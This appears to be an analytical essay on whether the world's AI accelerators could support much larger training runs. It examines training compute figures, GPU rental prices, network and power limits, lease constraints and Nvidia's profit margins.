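The 10²⁶ row matters because Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less training computation than this. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that some took considerably less and that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training computation, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to backslashN, the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting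 feedback. A figure for the first stage alone would leave out this large and growing part of training.

Most of these models therefore needed less than 3% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, if each run lasted 100 days at 35% utilisation. This may not hold for other companies. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. Labs also have a competitive reason to keep such figures secret, so there is little to compare Anthropic's figures with.

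The run would need more chips at lower utilisation. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than the first stage of training because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 5% to 20% for it. If half of the 10²⁶ FLOP came from reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would need about 74,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days instead of 33,000. The increase would be large for the lab's budget, but the total would still be only about 0.5% of the world's running capacity.

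The sum above uses the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For most chips this makes no difference, because they are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, like the H100. But Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment under backslashN's post. A fleet of Rubins would therefore do less than half as much 16-bit training as its total in H100-equivalents implies. Few if any of the chips running at the end of 2025 were Rubins, but later totals will need this correction if developers continue to train in 16-bit.

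Larger runs are probably on the way. Nesov guesses that a model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same calculation, it would need about 500,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or more than 40% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The fleet has grown since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2.74 per H100-equivalent hour, about the market rate in October, that would pay for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for the quarter, or more if Anthropic's long-term contracts are cheaper. A run of this size would still take up nearly a third of those chips, compared with the few per cent that most Claude models needed.

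The amount of spare capacity depends on whether a training run can use chips worldwide or only those of one lab. The world's running capacity was about a hundred times what a run like Grok 4's would occupy if spread over 100 days. OpenAI's capacity was about ten times what such a run would occupy, or five times if OpenAI kept all its inference going and stopped all other research. A single lab could therefore do a run several times larger than the largest known one with the chips it already controls. A run much larger than that would require chips that other companies are using now.

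### Whether the remaining chips are spare or busy

Rental prices are the best available test of whether many accelerators are idle, because owners would cut the price of idle chips until someone rented them. An H100 and its share of the server and other equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 15 cents an hour, plus something for cooling. The owner has already paid for the chip, so renting it out for 50 cents an hour is better than leaving it idle. A widespread glut should push rents far below $1 an hour.

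This has not happened since the H100 came out. In 2023 there was a widespread shortage of H100s, and rents were high. The price of one-year contracts fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's documentation. The often-quoted fall from about $8 to about $2 by late 2024 is larger because it starts from the price of scarce short-term rentals at the height of the shortage, which few large users can have paid for long.

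A fall of that size does not show that chips were idle. New accelerators have historically offered about 30% more computation per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI, and older chips have to become cheaper to compete with them. That improvement alone should have reduced the price of a $3 contract in 2023 to about $2.30 a year later. The extreme prices for short-term rentals disappeared when the shortage ended, but customers still rented the chips for far more than they cost to run.

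SemiAnalysis reported a 40% rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts for 2026, somewhat more than the roughly 30% rise in general GPU-hour prices that Epoch AI reported in May. Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause, because both were signing large new contracts. Rent for a four-year-old chip does not usually rise while much better models are on sale.

By mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals from smaller cloud companies put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was nearly 30% higher, at $3.53, but it came from only 36 listings, and the prices people actually paid are a better guide. If H100 rents had fallen since 2023 as fast as new chips improved, they would have been about $1.40, half the index. The comparison is rough because one price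 is for one-year contracts and the other covers a mixture of rentals, but the difference is large enough to show that H100s were in strong demand.

The newest figures also show no glut. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the implied rent of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour in the week to 28 November. The rent of the B300, a later version with more memory, fell to $10.85, while H100 rents rose. The B200's price was about $3.80 per H100-equivalent, so users were paying more per unit of computing power for the newer chip than for the H100. They may value its larger memory, or needing fewer chips and links for a given job. A single week's movements mean little, but all these prices are many times the cost of the electricity the chips use.

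The high rents suggest that the chips Google and Meta use for their own products are also put to valuable use, although rents do not measure that value directly. These companies could rent out more of their chips, and Google already rents many to outside customers. If the chips used to choose advertisements earned less than the market rent, their owner would have a reason to move them to another use. This inference assumes that owners respond to such incentives.

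Another limitation is that a rented chip may still be idle. A company with a two-year contract pays for its GPUs whether or not it has work for them, and the idle periods between experiments that Denain and Wu describe occur on paid-for chips. There may be a good deal of such slack, and it doesn't show up in rents unless the tenant can sublet. Better scheduling could free some of it for training, but no one has published a reliable estimate of how much. Chips still waiting for installation or electricity do not appear in rents either.

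xAI's deal with Anthropic suggests how much a large block of spare capacity was worth. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The real price is lower by an unknown amount because the sum also covers chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

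### What it costs to divert a busy chip

Diverting a busy chip to training has an opportunity cost, because the chip stops doing other work. This cost is the rent on a replacement chip if the lab can get one, and otherwise the value of the displaced work.

At $2.74 an hour per H100-equivalent, a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 33,000 of them for 100 days costs about $220 million. That is less than 5% of what Anthropic spent on R&D computing in the first half of 2026, which was at least $4.5 billion if "most" of its bill means more than half. A run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion at the same price. Several companies could afford that, and rents at this level do not prevent them from training larger models.

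The cost is much higher if the chips come from serving customers and the lab can't replace them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of its computing bill went to serving customers, so each dollar spent on that computing brought in more than $5 of revenue. At this average rate, moving $220 million worth of computing from customers to training would lose Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the company could cut free or low-priced use first or make some customers wait, but it would still be a strong reason to look elsewhere for the chips.

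A lab could also take chips for a larger training run from its experiments, but this would slow research. Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by R&D computing to the power 0.45. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would have taken 330,000 of OpenAI's H100-equivalents for 100 days in late 2025. OpenAI used half of its fleet for R&D, and the run would have needed 38% of that half. If all of these chips had come from experiments, the model implies that progress would have slowed by about 19% during the run. The exponents are uncertain, but the result helps explain why a lab might not train the largest model it can. A lab that keeps more chips for experiments may sooner find better methods, which can improve every later model.

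Companies do divert some computing capacity from other uses to frontier AI. Meta began giving more of its capacity to frontier AI in late 2025, when it decided that catching up with other labs was worth more than some of the alternatives. It also rented chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it did not have to take all the extra capacity from its advertising systems. Meta's own fleet was larger than OpenAI's, which suggests that its managers' willingness to divert chips mattered at least as much as the number of chips it had.

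Today's rental price understates the cost of much larger runs. At $2.74 an hour, a million H100-equivalents would cost $6.6 billion for 100 days, about two thirds of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. But a million is about 6% of all the capacity running at the end of 2025, and long contracts and the owners' own products take up much of the rest. Renting that many at short notice would drive up the price, and the buyer would have to outbid users whose chips earn far more than $2.74 an hour.

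## Whether those chips could be used for one training run

The argument's second premise is that the owners of spare capacity can use it for training. A developer that could pay for a million H100-equivalents would still have to get them working on the same model. By a rough estimate, one developer could assemble about a tenth of the world's running capacity within a year. Networks would allow a larger run, but most of the other chips are unavailable because another company owns them or has a long lease on them.

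### Why the chips have to exchange data

During training, the chips work through text in batches, often of millions of tokens (words or parts of words). From each batch they calculate a gradient, a list of how much to change every parameter, and update the model before starting the next batch. One slow chip or connection can therefore hold up thousands of other chips.

A large model also doesn't fit on one chip. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers divide both the text and the model among many chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes several ways to do this, including:

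- Data parallelism: groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. They combine their gradients once per batch.
- Pipeline parallelism: different chips hold different layers of the model, and each passes its results to the next.
- Tensor parallelism: several chips share a single matrix multiplication. They exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so developers do this only over the fastest links.

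Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, trained 64 copies of the model at once. They split each copy into eight groups of layers and spread each group over eight chips, using 4,096 GPUs in total.

As more chips join a training run, each spends more time waiting for data. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured this by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 8 to 2,048 H100s, keeping the amount of text per chip constant. Up to 128 chips, exchanging data added little time because most of it happened while the chips were calculating. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the work done per chip fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did only about ten times as much work. Each chip still drew almost as much power, 620 watts instead of 658.

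The losses were greater when the researchers kept the batch the same size and divided it among more chips. Utilisation fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to less than 15% on 256, so 16 times as many chips sped up training less than sixfold.

These results probably overstate the problem for the largest runs. The model was small, so each chip had little arithmetic to do between exchanges, and the batch in the second test was only 32 pieces of text. Fernandez and colleagues also found that splitting the model across chips, as well as the text, could reduce the time chips spent waiting. Meta's 72-day run on 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B works out at about 40% utilisation, as high as in their 16-GPU test.

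### How large a run the network allows

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of up to three months would start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger models need more data and therefore more updates. To finish in the same time, a developer has to make each update faster by spreading it over more chips. Each chip then multiplies smaller pieces of the matrices, and eventually moving the pieces takes longer than multiplying them. A developer could go beyond this point by accepting that chips would be idle more often.

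Latency, the minimum delay in sending any message, sets a harder limit. Suppose a model has N parameters and L layers, and its developer trains it on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens. If every update needs four exchanges per layer, and each exchange takes t seconds, the exchanges alone take:

(20N ÷ B) × 4 × L × t

A model with 400 trillion parameters would spend about three months of training on exchanges, assuming batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding chips would not make it faster.

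Both limits are far beyond the largest runs developers had the chips for. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times larger than Grok 4's, would need about 6.6 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 35% utilisation. The five leading labs together had about 6.1 million at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI made this estimate when the largest known run was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and expected runs to reach the limit in around three years. But the limit was 400 times that run by its own figures, and would take nearly four years to reach at growth of four- to fivefold a year. The limit may also be too low. It depends on how fast developers can enlarge their batches as models grow, since larger batches mean fewer updates. Zhang and colleagues found in a paper published a few days before Epoch AI's that batches could grow faster than Epoch AI had assumed. If so, efficiency starts to fall only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

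The H100 servers that Fernandez and colleagues used connected eight chips with Nvidia's fastest links. Nvidia's newer systems connect 72, so developers can use tensor parallelism across more chips. But Epoch AI calculated that the limit on the size of a training run was lower for the H100 than for the slower, older A100, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and links.

### Training across several sites

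A single site can already support a training run larger than any known one. Amazon's campus in Indiana, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, nearly three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A developer would have to connect several sites for a much larger run.

Distance is a problem mainly for the most frequent exchanges. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. For a model with 120 layers, tensor parallelism needs 480 exchanges per update. Over that distance they would add 2.4 seconds to every update, compared with about 4 milliseconds inside a data centre. Data parallelism combines gradients between sites only once per update, so the delay matters much less. A developer would therefore give each site its own copies of the model and use data parallelism between sites.

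The link between the sites has to carry a lot of data. One gradient for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes. Sending it in ten seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second, which is expensive but possible with many parallel fibre channels.

Hyperscalers are building such links. Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that it had connected its new sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometres apart, into one "AI superfactory". Glenn Lockwood, who used to design training clusters at Microsoft and now works for the data company VAST, writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that this type of site uses 450 megawatts and joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one network, and that Microsoft plans to train models across several regions. These plans are good evidence that Microsoft considers multi-site training practical. Its efficiency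 is unclear, since Microsoft did not name a model that it had trained this way or give its utilisation. Microsoft also designed these sites to work together, whereas a lab that rented chips from five cloud companies would probably not have such links between them.

Lockwood doubts that developers still need such large machines. He points to GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 at 15 times GPT-4o's price per token and withdrew within months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which he infers came from a smaller and older cluster, was much more successful. In data from a couple of dozen recent training runs, he also found that developers seemed to prefer runs of hours or days on clusters of moderate size.

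His evidence is limited because he had to infer which machine OpenAI used for the reasoning model, and the recent runs may not include any by the leading labs. He also assumes that ten times as many GPUs can finish a run in a tenth of the time, which is more optimistic than the measurements by Fernandez and colleagues. But his main point fits Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If labs can make better models without much larger runs, they have less reason to gather the chips for such runs.

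### How reinforcement learning changes the problem

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over separate sites than the first stage of training. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which is a form of inference. Each copy of the model needs only enough chips to run it, and the copies don't have to communicate with one another. They send their finished attempts to a central cluster, which updates the model's parameters and periodically sends the new ones back.

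Sending new parameters to the copies takes little network capacity. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in 20 seconds, while an attempt at a long task can take minutes or hours. The copies can therefore run in different buildings and on different types of chip, including chips with slow connections to the central cluster. But a copy may work with outdated parameters while it waits for new ones, which makes its attempts less useful for training.

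Reinforcement learning can take up most of a run's chips even when it accounts for only half of the FLOP. A 10²⁶ FLOP run that used half its FLOP for reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation would need 74,000 H100-equivalents, about 58,000 of them for reinforcement learning. If most of those 58,000 were generating attempts, well over half of the run could use loosely connected chips. Labs rarely publish reinforcement learning's share of a run, so it is uncertain, but a larger share makes more of the world's scattered capacity usable.

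### Chips without power or buildings

Chips that are already running have electricity and a building. A power shortage therefore mainly affects chips that buyers have not yet installed (about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's main estimate) and chips that factories have not yet delivered.

The most public example is Microsoft, which in October 2025 expected its shortage of cloud capacity to last until at least June 2026 (Foley 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*). In a podcast that became widely known that November, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that power was a bigger problem than a glut of chips. He said that without enough buildings close to power, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". The industry calls these buildings shells, meaning empty data centres with power and water ready for use. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reported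 that Microsoft did have GPUs it could not install for lack of shells, but gave no number.

In August 2026, the Guardian reported, based on internal documents, that Microsoft had installed about 2.2 million accelerators by the middle of the year, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). The newspaper compared this number with estimates based on the capacity of Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft, which does not publish its own count, said the Guardian's estimates were inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions.

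A count of 2.2 million accelerators is at least physically plausible. At 2,000 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would need 4.4 gigawatts. Microsoft (2026) said in July that it had added another gigawatt that quarter and was on track to roughly double its capacity in two years. At a gigawatt a quarter, it would add 8 gigawatts in that time, so it probably started with about 8. Some of that capacity runs ordinary cloud servers, but the rest seems to be enough for 2.2 million accelerators, so the count is only weak evidence that many chips lack power.

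Microsoft has since become faster at installing chips. In the year to June 2026, it nearly halved the time between the delivery of new GPUs and their first use in its largest regions, and it sold the extra capacity quickly. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that chips take less time to order than buildings take to build, so the company can buy chips late and slow its orders if demand falls. A company that times its purchases this way should not have many chips in storage for long.

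But Hood said in October that demand exceeded supply and that other companies had been slow to deliver capacity Microsoft was expecting (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft could still have chips in storage, because a company that lacks powered buildings can have waiting customers and uninstalled chips at the same time. Microsoft has not said how many uninstalled chips it has, if any.

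Some sites will have to wait much longer than a year for power. Microsoft has dropped its plan to be the main customer of a large data centre that the cloud company Nscale wants to build in Essex, England. Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had announced (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). The site might not get enough power from the grid until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). Chips meant for such a site can go elsewhere only if another building has power to spare.

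### Older chips

Age rules out little of the world's capacity. Capacity has grown about 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, so chips more than two years old make up only about 9% to 15% of the total in H100-equivalents, and those more than four years old 2% at most.

Developers have good reasons to leave these chips out of a large run. If fast and slow chips share the work equally, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. An A100 needs nearly twice as much per operation as an H100, because it draws up to 400 watts to the H100's 700 but has only about a third of the peak speed. An owner short of power may therefore prefer to replace it.

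Some owners are getting rid of A100s. In October 2026, someone offered 300 racks of decommissioned A100s on eBay, according to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*. Lockwood counts 19,200 GPUs, while the listing describes 9,600. Even 19,200 would amount to only about 6,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what is needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days.

### Owners and leases

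Ownership is a bigger obstacle. Five hyperscalers accounted for only about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest came from smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese customers and many others. A lab that wanted the chips in this second half would have to negotiate with many owners, and the clusters it got would be spread across many places. It could use them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but they would be little use for pretraining.

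Hyperscalers have larger blocks of chips, but each company has several uses for them. In January Hood described how Microsoft divided its new hardware among cloud customers, its own products such as Copilot, its research teams and the replacement of old equipment. Microsoft had also just moved some capacity to cloud customers, which it had freed by running its other work more efficiently. This supports the premise that owners can reassign chips, although Microsoft did not have to shut down a product to do so.

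Long leases make it harder to reassign chips. OpenAI signed a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers*. Anthropic has agreed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, or nearly $7 billion a year, for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

Such a contract prevents other developers from using the chips but makes them easier for the tenant to use. Anthropic has to pay for its Microsoft capacity either way, so moving it to a training run means giving up only the work the chips would otherwise have done.

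Microsoft's accounts give a rough idea of how much business is tied up in long contracts. In July 2026 its customers had committed to $678 billion of future purchases, of which Microsoft expected to record only about 30% as revenue within a year. The total includes office software as well as computing, so it is only a loose guide to how many chips will become available.

### A transfer from SpaceX to Anthropic

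Large transfers of capacity between companies do happen. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic got roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, about a quarter as many as it had at the end of 2025.

This transfer avoided most of the obstacles. The chips were at one site that already had power and a network for training, and a single owner could hand them over. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, they could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Anthropic may also use them to serve customers, and its need for serving capacity was growing fast.

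Few owners are in SpaceX's position. A cloud company whose chips are under contract has to wait for the contract to end, and its customers may want to renew. A company such as Google or Meta would have to take chips from its own products or AI lab. The Colossus deal shows that a lab can get a very large block of capacity within months when the owner has little use for it, but it is weak evidence that other owners would agree to similar deals.

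### How much one developer could assemble within a year

OpenAI had the largest estimated fleet of any lab at the end of 2025. Suppose it used all of its R&D capacity for a single run, found another block the size of Colossus 1, and rented some chips whose contracts were ending.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own R&D | 870,000 | Half of its fleet, with all other research stopped |
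| One large transfer | 300,000 | Another owner with a site like Colossus 1 |
| Contracts that end within a year | 300,000 | 30% of the 10 million outside the five labs, of which OpenAI wins a tenth |
| Total | 1.47 million | 9% of the 16 million running worldwide |

The last row before the total is the least certain, because the 30% is a guess based loosely on Microsoft's accounts and OpenAI would be bidding against the current renters and four other leading labs. If OpenAI won a third of the expiring contracts instead of a tenth, the total would be about 2.2 million, or 14% of the world's running capacity. If it found no chips elsewhere, it would have only its own 870,000, or 5%.

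In 100 days at 35% utilisation, 1.47 million H100-equivalents could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly nine times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. This is less than a quarter of the size at which Epoch AI expected networks to become a problem. But the chips would be at several sites, so utilisation would probably be below 35% unless much of the run was reinforcement learning. The lab would also have to stop all other research for those 100 days, so it would probably settle for a smaller run.

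A lab can add more capacity by buying or renting new chips than through transfers like these. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 390,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. That increase is more than twice what the transfer and expiring contracts in the table would provide. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. How many chips that money buys depends on their price and how many factories can make.

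## What Nvidia's margins add to the cost of training

The argument's third premise is that accelerator prices contain a margin that competition can cut. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after paying to make its products, and a developer who could buy at cost would get roughly twice as much computing power for the same money. But Nvidia could not get enough chips in 2026 to meet demand, so a lower price would not have increased the supply. It would only have changed who got the chips and who profited from them.

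### Nvidia's margin since 2024

Gross margin is the share of a sale price left after the direct cost of making the product. Something that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a gross margin of 75%. These are Nvidia's figures for selected quarters, under standard US accounting rules:

| Quarter ended | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 60.5% |
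| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130.0 billion | 71–72% |

The figures up to October 2025 come mainly from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, and the forecast comes from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). For the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia also reported an adjusted margin of 74.9%, which excludes some acquisition costs.

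Nvidia's margin was low in the April 2025 quarter because the company took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a chip it had designed for China and could no longer freely export there (*CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*). Without the charge, the margin would have been about 71%.

In the other quarters the margin stayed between 72% and 75%, while revenue more than tripled. Google, Amazon and AMD all had their own accelerators during this time, but their competition had not visibly reduced Nvidia's margin by October 2026. In the quarter ending that month, Nvidia's products cost about $29 billion to make and sold for $87 billion more.

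### What a B200 costs to make

Company accounts combine many products. For a single chip, the best public estimate is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Epoch AI estimates these costs for one B200, a Blackwell chip:

| Component | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
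| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Processor | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The last row is what remains of the $6,400 after the other four.

The B200's processor is cheap. It consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer and that the most likely share of working dies is 60%. About 65 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so 39 would work, enough for 19 processors at about $890 each. Even if only 40% worked, a processor would cost about $1,300.

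Memory costs more than three times as much as the processor. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $15 per gigabyte, and the B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as the H100.

A failed package also destroys the dies and memory inside it. If a fifth of packages fail, Nvidia has to buy five sets of parts for every four chips it can sell, which adds about $950 to the cost of each chip. Epoch AI considers $420 to $1,700 plausible. It also derives its packaging figure indirectly, by estimating how much of TSMC's packaging revenue comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and dividing that by the 4.5 to 5 million chips it expects Nvidia to ship.

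Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, which implies a margin of 79% to 84%. Errors of a few hundred dollars in the cost of any one part barely change the margin. At a price of $35,000, it would still be 77% if the chip cost $8,000 to make. Memory could change it more, because memory prices can rise a great deal. If they doubled, the chip would cost about $10,000 to make and the margin would fall from 82% to 71%.

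### Why the chip's margin is higher than the company's

Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in servers or larger systems, with other components that probably have lower margins. Suppose it sells a B200 for $35,000 along with $15,000 worth of other parts that cost it $7,500. The margin is 82% on the chip, 50% on the other parts and 72% on the whole sale. The company's accounts also include gaming hardware and losses on unsold stock, such as the H20 charge.

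Neither margin subtracts the cost of research. Developing a new accelerator and its software takes thousands of engineers, and Nvidia records their salaries under operating expenses, along with sales and administrative costs. Operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, or 8% of revenue, down from 12% two years earlier. After paying them, Nvidia still had an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

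Research spending therefore explains little of Nvidia's current margin. Its prices would have been two thirds lower if the company had charged just enough to cover manufacturing and operating expenses, and three quarters lower if it had covered manufacturing alone.

Research takes up a much larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue, because designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a hundred thousand or ten million. A company with a tenth of Nvidia's revenue and the same operating expenses would spend 79% of its revenue on those expenses. A competitor could manage with less, since Nvidia's expenses also cover work on games, cars and its own AI models. But it could not sell at manufacturing cost for long, so competition is unlikely to remove the whole margin.

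Nvidia's costs also include its suppliers' profits. The $17,000 for a wafer includes TSMC's profit, and the price of memory includes the memory makers'. The total profit in the price of a B200, across the whole supply chain, is therefore larger than Nvidia's own margin.

### What a lower margin would buy

If a product has a gross margin of m, its price is:

cost ÷ (1 − m)

At a margin of 75%, a chip's price is four times its cost, and at 50% it is twice its cost. A fall from 75% to 50% would therefore halve the price.

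The saving on a whole data centre is smaller. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt of data centre costs about $60 billion, and that Nvidia's part of this can be about $40 billion with its new Vera Rubin systems, which combine Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's own processors and networking. With Hopper chips, Nvidia's part was $18 billion of roughly $30 billion. Its share has risen from about 60% to two thirds, although a customer that buys networking from another supplier will pay Nvidia less. Consistent with this, Nvidia expects a planned campus in Ohio to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of hardware, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt.

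If Nvidia's products account for two thirds of the cost and its margin starts at 75%, a fixed budget would go this much further:

| Nvidia's new margin | Price of its products | Cost of the whole system | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (no change) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 60% | 63% | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 33% | 56% | 1.8 times |
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 2.0 times |

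The first cuts to Nvidia's margin help most. Cutting it from 75% to 50% lets the same budget buy one and a half times as much computing capacity. Cutting it from 50% to zero raises that amount by only another third, because by then buildings, power equipment and other suppliers' products make up most of the cost.

Including electricity would change these results very little. A gigawatt of power for a year costs about $0.9 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $12 billion a year for the data centre if the owner spreads its $60 billion cost over five years.

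Even if lower prices doubled the compute a budget could buy, the gain would match only five months of growth in the largest training runs, which have grown fivefold a year. Cutting Nvidia's margin to 50% would match three months of growth. That growth depended on companies spending more each year, though, so a price cut would matter more if their budgets stopped growing.

Vladimir Nesov considered that case and calculated an upper limit for what removing the margin could add. He started with a reference design for a cluster of H100s and estimated what a campus with 100,000 of them would cost per chip:

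- $33,800 for the chip's share of the servers
- $8,200 for networking in the reference design
- $2,000 for the extra networking that a larger campus needs
- $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power

The total is $49,000. Nesov then assumed that 90% of the server price was margin. Removing that margin would save $30,420, or 62% of the total, and leave a cost of $18,580. (He gave the saving as $30,900, apparently a slip, but his percentage is right.) The same budget would then buy 2.6 times as many chips (49,000 ÷ 18,580).

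He compared this with the normal improvement in hardware, which he put at 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. At that rate, a 2.6-fold gain takes 2.9 years:

log 2.64 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 2.9

Nesov rounded the saving down to 60% and got 2.8 years. At his rate, a 2,000-fold increase in training computation on a constant budget would take about 22.5 years, so removing the margin would shorten the wait by about an eighth. At the slower rate that Epoch AI found for accelerators, 30% a year, the same gain would save 3.7 years.

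A 90% margin on the servers is probably too high. Epoch AI's estimate for the newer B200 is lower, and servers contain ordinary processors and other parts with lower margins. Removing a 75% margin would give a 2.1-fold gain, equal to about 2.2 years at Nesov's rate. But Nesov did not count Nvidia's profit on networking, which is part of its two-thirds share of a new data centre. Removing a 90% margin on that whole share would give a 2.5-fold gain. His limit is therefore about right as a generous estimate.

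The gain also comes only once, because after the margin has gone, computing can get cheaper only through better chips or lower costs elsewhere. Nesov pointed out that if the price cut came soon, it would speed up the growth expected before 2030 and make the slowdown afterwards sharper. Google, one of the leading developers, already has part of this gain because it avoids much of Nvidia's margin by using its own TPUs.

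### When factories fix the number of chips

All these calculations assume that a buyer with more purchasing power can get more chips. This isn't true for buyers as a whole when factories are already at full capacity. Suppose factories can make a million chips a year and buyers have $35 billion to spend on them. If the price falls from $35,000 to $17,500, the buyers have enough money for two million chips, but the factories can still make only one million.

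A lower chip price may not reach the companies that train models, because many of them rent their chips. At the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour, a B200 would bring in about $83,000 if rented for a whole year. That is more than twice what the chip costs, and about 1.6 times the cost of the chip and its share of the data centre, if the chip were two thirds of that total. Few owners earn that much, since long contracts are cheaper and chips are not always rented out, but the gap between rent and cost is large. If Nvidia halved the price of the B200, cloud companies would pay less for each chip, but the rent would stay about the same because it depends on the supply of chips and the demand for them.

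Huang said in August that renting out GPU time was "insanely profitable" for Nvidia's customers. He had an interest in telling investors this, but high rental prices support the claim.

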